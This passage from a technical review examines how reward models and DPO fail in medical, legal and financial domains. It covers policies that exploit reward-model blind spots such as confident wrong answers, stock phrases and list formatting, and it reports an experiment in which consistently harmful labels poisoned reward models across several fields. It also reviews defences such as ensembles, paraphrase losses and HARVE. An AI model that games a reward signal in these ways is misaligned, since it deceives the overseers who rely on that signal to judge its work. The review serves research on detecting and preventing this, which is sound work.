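It is unclear how far a judge could improve on 69 per cent. In a check of 84 uncertain cases, all three practitioners agreed on most of the six qualities, which suggests that a better judge could score well above that. But in the project that produced 7,034 medical examples, any two physicians agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. If the image questions produced as much disagreement, the best judge was already close to human performance.

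Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on 10,000 examples. Its agreement with the practitioners rose from 52.2 per cent to 57.5 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and to 54.9 per cent with DPO. The preferred answers came from a larger model in the same family, not from clinicians, so the experiment does not show what effect the same number of clinicians' labels would have.

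A judge that matches clinicians 69 per cent of the time could still be useful in training, unless its mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can exploit. For example, the judge might favour confident descriptions of images that it cannot read properly.

### Why can DPO teach style instead of medicine?

Many developers avoid the cost of expert comparisons by using existing answers. They train with DPO, treating the reference answer from a medical dataset as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, studied the effect on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. During training, the model became better at ranking reference answers above its own, and its answers shrank towards the length of the references, but its medical accuracy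 hardly improved.

Examples from the paper show that brevity may have little to do with correctness. When asked whether a chest X-ray showed normal costophrenic angles, the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs, the original model correctly answered yes and explained what this meant, while the DPO-trained model answered only "No". For another X-ray, the DPO-trained model's one-word "No" was right and the original model's long answer was wrong.

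The problem arises because the two answers in a pair differ in more than their medical content. Suppose the reference answer is "Left lung" and the model writes "The abnormality in this image appears to be in the right lung." Only one word is medically wrong, but the answers also differ in length and phrasing, and similar differences recur across pairs. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the words in an answer, so the loss falls whether the model learns to find the correct lung or just to be brief. Brevity is easier to learn because it doesn't require using the image.

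Once the model has learned the style, it also has much less reason to learn the medicine. Let $m$ be the margin by which DPO's implicit reward favours the preferred answer, and suppose that it has two parts:

$$m = m_{\text{style}} + m_{\text{medical}}$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope with respect to either part of $m$ has size $\sigma(-m)$. Before training, both parts are zero and the slope is 0.5. If the model learns enough about style to make $m_{\text{style}} = 4$, the slope falls to 0.018, even if $m_{\text{medical}}$ is still zero. The training signal for the medical difference is then about 28 times weaker, although the model already ranks almost every pair correctly.

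A larger margin can be misleading even in a text-only model. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that DPO sharply increased the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect medical answers in a 0.1-billion-parameter model, but changed its accuracy only slightly.

### Does matching the style of the two answers help?

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tried to solve the problem with on-policy pairs, which start from the model's own answers. If an answer is wrong, a second language model replaces only the incorrect words, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer. If the answer is right, the second model adds a plausible error, and the altered version becomes the rejected answer. Both answers then have nearly the same length and phrasing, so the medical detail is almost the only difference left to learn. They also tried pairs in which both answers had the short style of the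 references.

The table shows accuracy for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, on two sets of questions about scans and X-rays. Closed questions have a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no, while open questions do not.

| Training pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference answer preferred to the model's answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
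| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style (on-policy) | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

When the two answers in a pair differed in style, accuracy rose by 2 or 3 points on closed questions and barely changed or fell on open ones. On-policy pairs raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points on SLAKE but helped much less on VQA-RAD, where pairs in the reference style did better. Giving both answers the same style therefore mattered more than whose style it was. VQA-RAD has only about 450 test questions, so the differences there could partly be chance.

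Even with matched pairs, DPO gives no extra weight to the words that decide whether an answer is correct. The researchers tested a loss that rewards only the edited words and also trains on images in which noise hides the relevant area. With the same on-policy pairs, it raised accuracy on SLAKE from 64.3 to 68.1 per cent. They then compared the rewards that three trained models gave to the medical words in correct X-ray reports. If the methods were equally good, each model would give the highest reward in a third of the reports. The model trained with the new loss did so in 59 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the DPO model.

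Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they trained two medical models with nine versions of DPO. One test measured the percentage of findings in a reference X-ray report that also appeared in the model's report. LLaVA-Med scored 15.8 per cent before training. Eight versions used the reference as the preferred answer, and seven of these lowered the score by 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points. The ninth, which used the model's own outputs for both answers in each pair, raised it by 2.5 points. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the references lowered it by 4.9 points, which suggests that imitating the references caused the drop. The other model's results changed by a point at most, so the damage depends on the model as well as the pairs.

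One version of DPO on reference answers did reduce severe misreadings in LLaVA-Med's image captions. Two experts reviewed 40 captions and found severe misreadings in 82.5 per cent before training, 50 per cent after DPO and 85 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. But minor misreadings rose from 7.5 to 30 per cent with DPO.

Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 pairs around the mistakes the experts had found. GPT-4o changed one kind of detail in each reference answer, such as replacing "left" with "right", and kept the length and tone the same. Training on these pairs with ordinary DPO raised LLaVA-Med's average accuracy on image questions from 38.7 to 45.5 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent for the best of the nine earlier versions. The experts had reviewed only 80 cases to identify the mistakes, and no clinician had to compare the 10,000 pairs.

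## Do reward models hold up in law, finance and other professional fields?

Reward models usually give the better of two legal answers a higher score, but they often miss errors that would matter to a client, such as a missing part of a legal test or a deleted caveat. They make similar mistakes on everyday questions, so the unfamiliar field explains only part of the problem. Most of the evidence comes from law, with much less on finance, science and engineering.

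### Which flawed legal answers score well?

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that edits a reward model's final layer, and introduces RewardHackBench, a test of which flaws cause reward models to misjudge answers. The test has 1,203 pairs of answers, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one specific flaw, and three law students checked the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The flawed answers keep the structure of the good ones and are only 1 per cent longer on average, so length can explain little of the result. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of everyday instructions.

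The researchers kept 967 pairs for the final test, 548 professional and 419 general, and ran eight open reward models on them. The models ranked the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows the results for the eight professional flaws, with invented examples.

| Flaw | Example | Good answer preferred (average) | Range across the eight models |
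|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | *Harlow v. Denby Homes*, a case that does not exist, in an answer about a broken boiler | 77% | 34–98% |
| Legalese padding | "The contract is void" becomes "The said contract is void *ab initio*" | 78% | 61–87% |
| Citation inflation | A famous free-speech ruling in an answer about a garden fence | 71% | 46–96% |
| Missing elements | A test for negligence with duty, breach and harm, but not causation | 62% | 46–79% |
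| Reversed burden of proof | "The accused must prove their innocence" | 97% | 87–100% |
| Siding with the user | "Yes, faded paint counts as damage", to a landlord who wants to keep a deposit | 84% | 51–99% |
| Disclaimers instead of an answer | "This is a complex area, so please consult a lawyer" | 87% | 64–99% |
| Removed caveats | "A court will probably enforce this" becomes "A court will enforce this" | 60% | 21–77% |

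Each flaw was tested on only about 70 pairs, so a single model's result could be off by 10 points or so. That margin doesn't explain the worst result, from the 3-billion-parameter model GRM-Llama-3.2, which preferred the good answer only 21.4 per cent of the time when the caveats had been removed from the other.

Missing elements are probably hard to spot because nothing in the flawed answer is false. A reader has to know the legal test to notice the gap. A reversed burden of proof is much easier to spot, perhaps because the rest of the answer is unchanged and may contradict it. Legalese padding is the least serious flaw because it does not change the legal conclusion.

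### Do larger reward models do better?

The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9 per cent, below models with 3 billion (82.8) and 8 billion (84.1). Liu and colleagues conclude that size alone does not solve the problem. But their averages mix professional and general pairs, and separating the two changes the ranking.

| Reward model | Parameters | Professional pairs | General pairs |
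|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 66.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 80.7% | 58.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 77.9% | 63.7% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 82.7% | 76.4% |

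On professional pairs, the largest model tied for first with a model about a seventh of its size. The model families also differ in training data and methods, which seem to matter at least as much as size.

The two InternLM2 models allow a fairer comparison. The larger one did 9 points better on professional pairs, and more than half of that gain came from rejecting answers that sided with the user. But it scored only 79 per cent at rejecting irrelevant citations, compared with 96 per cent for the smaller model. A larger model may contain more legal knowledge and still overrate answers that look well sourced.

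### Is the law itself the problem?

RewardHackBench gives little direct evidence of a failure of transfer, where a reward model catches some kind of error in everyday answers but misses it in professional ones. Five of the eight models did better on the professional pairs than on the general ones. This does not necessarily mean that law is easier, because most of the general pairs come from sets designed to fool a judge. Still, a low score on a legal test does not by itself show that the legal subject matter caused it.

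The same eight models also did badly on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a general benchmark. Seven of them preferred the better chat answer in fewer than a third of pairs, and their results on code ranged from 25 to 52 per cent. Performance can also drop from one general benchmark to another. *JudgePanel* (2026) gives the example of Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained as a judge, which does well on RewardBench but poorly on JudgeBench.

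The models' errors on removed caveats seem to reflect a general weakness, because Fein and colleagues found the same bias against expressions of doubt in answers to ordinary questions. Errors on missing legal elements are more likely to reflect a failure of transfer, since spotting those gaps takes legal knowledge. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the same models more easily detect gaps in matched everyday pairs, such as recipes with and without a missing step.

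### Are general-purpose models better judges of legal answers?

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are both called LegalRewardBench. One, published in October, covers Chinese law, and the other, published in September, uses criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the Chinese benchmark, *LegalRewardBench*, by collecting answers from about 30 language models to 41 kinds of task, ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, and a simple rule or a language model scored the answers. Five master's students in law then checked pairs of answers with clearly different scores. The checking took 560 hours and left 1,331 pairs, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

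When prompted to compare the two answers, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better one 86.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 83.7 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned reward models scored between 62.6 and 78.3 per cent. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most reliable legal judges and that fine-tuned reward models transfer less well.

That is useful advice for anyone choosing a judge today, but the comparison mostly reflects how much more capable the leading general models are. The fine-tuned models had at most 8 billion parameters. Comparing them with their own base models gives a different result.

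| Base model | Base model prompted as a judge | Reward models fine-tuned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 67.0%, 68.9%, 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1%, 78.3% |

Fine-tuning on general preferences usually improved legal judgement slightly, and in one case by 15 points, but it could not make up for a weaker base model.

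Clearer evidence of a transfer problem comes from two versions of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that the Llama version leads on RewardBench 2 by 83.8 to 77.9 per cent. But the Qwen version leads on the Chinese legal pairs, by 78.1 to 70.9 per cent. A developer who relied on the general benchmark would have picked the model that did worse on the legal pairs. The reversal may be due to the Chinese language rather than the law, and only a test of the same models on legal answers in English could separate the two explanations.

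Legal training did not guarantee that a model could judge legal answers well either. LegalOne-8B, a language model built for law, chose the better answer in 83.5 per cent of the pairs testing legal knowledge, but in only 54.8 per cent of those testing legal writing.

Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on 39,000 legal preference pairs. The untrained Qwen3 8B had an accuracy of 75.7 per cent. Training it to output a score lowered this to 73.0 per cent, while training it to write out its judgement raised it to 79.0. With the weaker Qwen2.5 7B, both kinds of training improved accuracy, by 5 to 7 points. Showing the untrained Qwen3 8B a reference answer worked better than either kind of training, raising its accuracy to 82.3 per cent. GPT-5.2 labelled the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on the same number of comparisons by lawyers would work.

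The benchmark probably overstates how well AI judges perform. A language model scored most of the answers first, and the researchers kept only pairs where a student agreed with the model about which answer was better. This may have removed cases that AI judges tend to get wrong. The better answers were also a third longer on average, which would help any judge that favours longer answers.

Still, the ranking was useful in practice. The researchers had ten of the judges pick the best of four answers from a small Qwen model to questions from two other Chinese legal tests. The judges ranked in almost the same order as on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The best judge raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, while the worst lowered it slightly to 50.9. However, picking from four answers is very mild optimisation, and Malik and colleagues found that success in best-of-n sampling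 did not guarantee success in reinforcement learning.

### Can a reward model tell when the evidence is missing?

A legal assistant often searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. If the search misses the relevant passage, the right response is to say so. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built the Australian benchmark to test whether reward models prefer that response.

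They took 100 questions written by experts and gave each one six sets of passages. Three sets included the passage with the answer among nine irrelevant ones, and three left it out. Four language models answered every question with every set. When the passage was present, the labelling rules ranked an attempted answer above a refusal, and an answer supported by the passages above an unsupported one. When it was missing, they ranked a refusal above any attempt. Another language model applied these rules, which produced 1,220 preference pairs. No lawyer checked the labels, although three further AI judges would have produced the same preference for 92 per cent of the pairs.

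Length was a serious confound. Refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens and attempts to answer about 100, and 78 per cent of the pairs compared a refusal with an attempt. Franzone and colleagues trained language models with DPO, which adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, each token adds about −0.22, so a 12-token refusal totals −2.7 and a 104-token answer −23.2. The refusal scores higher whether or not the passages contain the answer. Averaging over tokens removes this difference, but a model can still learn that short, formulaic text tends to be preferred or rejected.

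To reduce the problem, the researchers had a language model rewrite the short answers as two or three sentences. They then measured how often Ministral-8B preferred the right answer after training on different pairs.

| Training pairs | Right answer preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about using retrieved passages | 67.6% |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 81.8% |
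| General pairs and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

The last two results are hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test pairs in the same way, which also changed the task. When the passage was present, the losing answer had usually been an unnecessary refusal, and the rewriting replaced it with a confident answer based on general knowledge. Nearly all the remaining refusals were therefore correct, so a model could do well on pairs containing a refusal by always preferring the refusal.

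A general test without this rewriting gives better evidence. After training on both kinds of pairs, Ministral-8B preferred a correct refusal 78 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent, and became better at rejecting unnecessary refusals. The training therefore seems to have taught it something about when to refuse.

The weakness also appears outside law. On the same general test, Skywork-Reward-8B preferred a correct refusal only 2 per cent of the time. General training pairs improved Ministral-8B's legal results more than the original legal pairs did, which suggests that the model mainly lacked a general skill.

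Legal reasoning seems to transfer less easily. Training raised Ministral-8B's score on yes-or-no questions about American housing law from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent. Before training, the model had answered yes to almost everything. Its score on American bar exam questions rose only from 56.4 to 60.7 per cent, which could be due to chance because the test had just 117 questions. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 percentage points on either test.

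### Can bad labels in one field spread to others?

A specialist team may fine-tune a good public reward model on a small set of its own comparisons. Puri and Prakash tested what happens when those comparisons are consistently wrong. They used the two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 described above, whose original training included 26 million comparisons.

DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 financial ones, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one of similar length and caution. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly identify the likely cause, but the sound one tells the parent to have the child seen that day, while the harmful one says an emergency visit is usually unnecessary. The researchers labelled the harmful answer as preferred in every pair and trained each reward model on one field. They tested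 each model on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model so that a familiar writing style could not explain the results.

Before this training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any pair. The table shows how often they preferred it afterwards in five of the fields and overall.

| Field tested | Llama, medical training | Llama, financial training | Qwen, medical training | Qwen, financial training |
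|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Finance | 83% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Law | 97% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 85% | 89% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| All eight fields | 88% | 98% | 92% | 96% |

The two versions gave similar results on advice but differed more on open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored. On those questions, the Llama version preferred the harmful answer 37 per cent of the time after financial training, and the Qwen version 51 per cent. Medical training had a smaller effect, with figures of 17 and 24 per cent.

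As a control, the researchers trained each version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama version then preferred harmful advice in 9.5 per cent of the test pairs and the Qwen version in 7.3 per cent. Harmful labels therefore caused most of the reversal, but even harmless ones made both versions somewhat worse. The polite answers were also longer, more hedged and less specific, which may partly explain this effect.

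The size of the scores helps to explain how so few pairs could have such a large effect. This kind of reward model scores an answer by multiplying its internal summary of the answer by a fixed set of weights. In the Llama version, the paper's measurements imply that sound advice originally scored about 30 on average and harmful advice about −7. Politeness training shrank this gap from 37 points to 3 without reversing it. Training on harmful medical labels also shrank the gap, but then reversed it by raising harmful advice to 2.6 while sound advice stayed near zero. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had narrowed sharply, but the model still preferred sound advice in 92 per cent of pairs.

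An ordinary benchmark would probably not have revealed the reversal. On RewardBench 2, the four damaged models lost only 3 to 5 points overall, and both damaged Llama versions still scored higher than the undamaged Qwen version. The damaged models also scored 82 to 90 per cent on the benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent, so those questions evidently do not test for this kind of plausible bad advice.

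Training language models directly on the same pairs had less effect. After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 67 to 71 per cent of test pairs, up from 25 per cent. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose only from 23 to about 30 per cent. This measure differs from a reward score, so the comparison is rough.

The results suggest that consistent errors in a small expert dataset can be dangerous outside the dataset's own field. Suppose a hospital's annotators regularly prefer reassuring answers to cautious ones. A reward model trained on their choices might also start to favour reassuring legal or financial advice, which physicians would be unlikely to check. A developer can look for this by testing the model on pairs of sound and harmful advice from several other fields, before and after fine-tuning.

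The study doesn't show how many wrong labels it takes to damage a reward model. Every label in the harmful sets was wrong, far more than in any real project should be, and the researchers didn't test a mixture of right and wrong labels. Random errors would probably do much less damage, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels. The fields may also have been more alike than real ones, because the researchers generated all the pairs in a similar way and the harmful answers tended to be more reassuring. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the damaged reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

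### How much is known about other professions?

Outside software, engineering seems to have no equivalent of RewardHackBench. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models were less affected by superficial changes in mathematics and code than in areas where quality is more subjective. That is mildly encouraging for engineering calculations, but it is little help in judging whether a reward model would detect an unsafe assumption in a bridge design.

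In science, the closest work tests whether reward models can learn researchers' opinions of new ideas. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each researcher, and *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trains reward models on scientists' ratings of hypotheses. Predicting which idea a scientist will like is a different task from detecting a mistake in an experiment.

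Long professional documents may cause additional problems for reward models. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of long research reports. One model picked the better report 61 per cent of the time and another only 39 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Finance has more evidence, but most of it concerns language models prompted as judges, not reward models trained on comparisons. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), an AI judge's scores for AI-built financial models correlated at only 0.20 with human experts' scores. A detailed rubric raised the correlation to 0.62, but the judge still scored the work too generously. *ICBCBench* (2026) reports more positive results. With rubrics written by experts, AI judges agreed with the experts on 72.9 per cent of pairs of financial reports, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

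The existing training data for finance does not use expert comparisons. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) used three language models to choose between answers about European financial regulation, and all three chose the same answer for only about 40 per cent of the questions. *Fin-PRM* (2025) rewards correct final answers and reasoning that mentions more of the relevant financial concepts. A policy could probably exploit the second reward by naming concepts without using them properly.

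Anyone building a proper test for finance will also have to decide what counts as an error. Song and Bai (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, graded professional analysts' models of the same company against one another, and the median score was 0.33. If a benchmark used one analyst's work as the correct answer, most other professionals would appear to fail it. A reward model could score low on such a test simply because it agreed with a different analyst.

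## Can the reward model or the training be made more robust?

Several methods make a reward model harder to exploit, and most of them need few or no new human labels. They work best on errors that differ from one reward model to the next, or that a developer can already describe. They usually don't correct a mistake that runs through all the labels. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from general chat, mathematics and code.

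### Can several reward models correct one another?

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same job. If only one of them overrates an answer, the others can reveal the error. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but one extreme score can still dominate an average. Pessimistic methods instead lower the reward when the models disagree. One takes the lowest score, and another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

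$$r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i)$$

The table shows three invented answers to a medical question, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and cautious | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Full of a stock phrase | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
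| Confident but wrong | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

Model 1 alone ranks the stock phrase first, and the mean still ranks it above the correct answer. Both pessimistic rules rank it last. But every rule in the last three columns ranks the confident wrong answer first, because all three models overrate it by about the same amount.

The scores must be on a common scale before they are combined, because otherwise a model that scored everything 5 points lower would always supply the minimum.

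*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with 25 per cent of labels reversed at random. In best-of-n sampling, pessimism almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved the gold reward by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

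Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in the same year. Their ensembles beat single reward models, and worked better when the members came from different pre-training runs, but they did not eliminate reward hacking. For example, policies trained to be helpful wrote more and more of their answers as lists, because every reward model in the ensemble overrated lists.

The two results are compatible. Coste and colleagues' labels contained random errors, which different models are likely to learn differently. Human annotators also make consistent errors, and every model trained on their labels can learn those.

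An ensemble needs no extra labels, only the computing power to train and run several reward models. A hospital can't pre-train its own language models, but it could build an ensemble from different public ones, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In a specialised field, though, using the ensemble's lowest score can penalise a correct answer. If only one model gives a high score to the correct diagnosis of a rare disease, that score is ignored.

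Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that training on only the lowest of several rewards produces uniformly mediocre answers. They instead train the policy on a weighted mixture of one trusted reward and the lowest of several. To save computing power, the rewards come from separate final layers on one shared model. Each layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the one with the smallest standard deviation supplies the trusted reward. Yan and colleagues report better results than standard RLHF on several general benchmarks. However, layers on a shared model probably have more errors in common than separately trained models do.

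### Can a single reward model allow for uncertainty?

A Bayesian reward model represents its scores as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. In Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, the score is a sum over many learned factors:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ appears in an answer, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor across all answers. Neither can be negative, and training pulls most of them towards zero unless the comparisons support them. The weight of a factor that tracks length should therefore shrink if the factor predicts preferences only occasionally, but it probably won't if annotators consistently prefer long answers.

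With 1,000 comparisons, the method got about the same RewardBench score as an ordinary reward model did with 20,000, which is the most encouraging result for a team with little data. On another benchmark, where the worse answers were deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

These tests used a small Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on general preferences. The method raised the model's average RewardBench score from 64.5 to 72.5 per cent with 40,000 comparisons, while an ensemble reached 65.2. But on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with the subtlest differences between answers, the model scored only 43.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When Duan and colleagues applied the method to a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, the average rose only from 93.1 to 93.6.

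They also trained two policies with PPO. Calculated from the individual scores, the first policy gained an average of 7.5 points across eight benchmarks and the second gained 0.2. Nearly two-thirds of the larger gain came from a single trivia test. Two people with doctorates compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51 per cent of the time and the starting model 31 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

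Disagreement between annotators is another possible warning sign. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward where either the models or the annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, so they are weak evidence about language models. The method also needs several labels for each item. Experts often disagree most about the most serious questions, as the three psychiatrists did about suicide and self-harm, so discounting would give the policy its weakest training on those questions.

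### Can training teach a reward model to ignore wording?

A developer can also teach a reward model which differences should not affect the score. Wu and colleagues, whose tests showed how easily rewording changes a ranking, trained a reward model on human ratings and on paraphrases written by a language model. If $s$ is the human rating of answer $y$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase, the loss is

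$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. With $\alpha = 10$, scoring the paraphrase 0.5 points lower than the original adds 2.5 to the loss. The second term doesn't use the rating, so the paraphrases don't need new human labels.

On Chat Hard, altering the text reduced accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. But the drop was smaller partly because accuracy on the original text was lower.

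| Chat Hard | Ordinary reward model | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original text | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy on altered text | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Drop (points) | 16.6 | 8.7 |

Accuracy on altered text rose by 3.6 points, while accuracy on the original text fell by 4.2. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both altered and original text. The method generalised beyond paraphrases to changes such as typos and irrelevant instructions. Picking the best of 64 answers with the new reward model gave better results than picking with the ordinary one, as did fine-tuning a policy on answers picked this way. Answers obtained with the new model won up to 59 per cent of comparisons judged by a language model.

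In law or medicine, the paraphrases are a risk. If one changes "may be enforceable" to "is enforceable", the second term trains the reward model to ignore a difference that matters. Experts would need to check a sample of them, although this should take less time than labelling comparisons.

Crome, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tries to teach a reward model which differences matter as well as which do not. A language model lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, and each rewrite forms a new pair with the original. Other new pairs keep two existing answers but attach them to an unrelated question. Two answers about chest pain are equally useless to someone asking how to bake bread, so the pair is a tie, however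 much the answers differ in length or style. For ties, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which superficial features the reward model has learned to like.

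Crome raised the average RewardBench score from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly. An earlier method of adding artificial pairs reached 82.5 per cent. Most of Crome's advantage over that method came from safety and reasoning questions, and it scored lower than the earlier method on Chat Hard in three of six comparisons. Crome also picked better answers in best-of-n sampling, but Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

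Crome needs no new human comparisons, and it worked on general questions with both the open model Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the language model that writes its pairs has to identify which details make an answer better or worse. A model without accurate information about safe doses, for example, can't reliably write a pair in which only the dose is wrong.

### Can an edit remove known errors?

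HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues tested on their mostly legal benchmark, changes a reward model without retraining it. It edits only the final layer's weights, $w$, which multiply the model's internal summary of an answer, $h$. Both are lists of numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Test the reward model on about 20 pairs for each type of error, and select the three or four types on which it does worst.
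2. Keep only the pairs in which it gave the flawed answer the higher score. There were about nine per type on average, and sometimes only three.
3. For each of these pairs, subtract the good answer's $h$ from the flawed answer's. Average the differences within each type and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $v_k$.
4. Build a matrix $P$ that extracts the part of any list lying along these directions or a combination of them.
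5. Subtract $\alpha$ times that part from the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, one for legal accuracy and one for confident wording, and $w = (2, 1)$. A good answer with $h = (3, 1)$ scores 7, and an overconfident version with $h = (3, 4)$ scores 10. The two answers differ only in the second number, so with $\alpha = 1$ the weights become $(2, 0)$ and both answers score 6. With $\alpha = 1.25$ the weights become $(2, -0.25)$, and the good answer scores 5.75 while the overconfident one scores 5.

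For the average pair used to find a direction, the edit multiplies the flawed answer's lead by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the lead, and a larger value reverses it. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so on average the edited models penalise the feature. A reward model edited to stop favouring overconfidence might therefore start to favour unnecessary caveats, which a policy could exploit.

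The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted errors, although its detailed results average about 24. The smallest model improved from 53.2 to 85.5 per cent. HARVE also beat fine-tuning on the same kinds of pairs, but the fine-tuning used a low learning rate and left the final layer unchanged, so stronger fine-tuning might have done better.

Accuracy on the errors that HARVE did not target fell for three of the eight models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all eight. Some losses were larger on RM-Bench, the general benchmark, where one model's score on code fell from 44.2 to 37.1 per cent and another's score on mathematics fell from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent. The average RM-Bench score still rose for seven models, but the researchers used RM-Bench results to help choose $\alpha$, so the benchmark wasn't a fully independent test.

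HARVE suits a small expert team because it needs few examples. Each type of error takes 20 pairs, so three or four types take 60 to 80, and the researchers used another 79 to choose $\alpha$. Experts have to identify the errors and check the pairs, but a language model can write the flawed answers. The team also needs access to the reward model's weights. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with an edited reward model, and a policy in training could find errors that the 20 pairs did not cover.

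### Does updating the reward model during training help?

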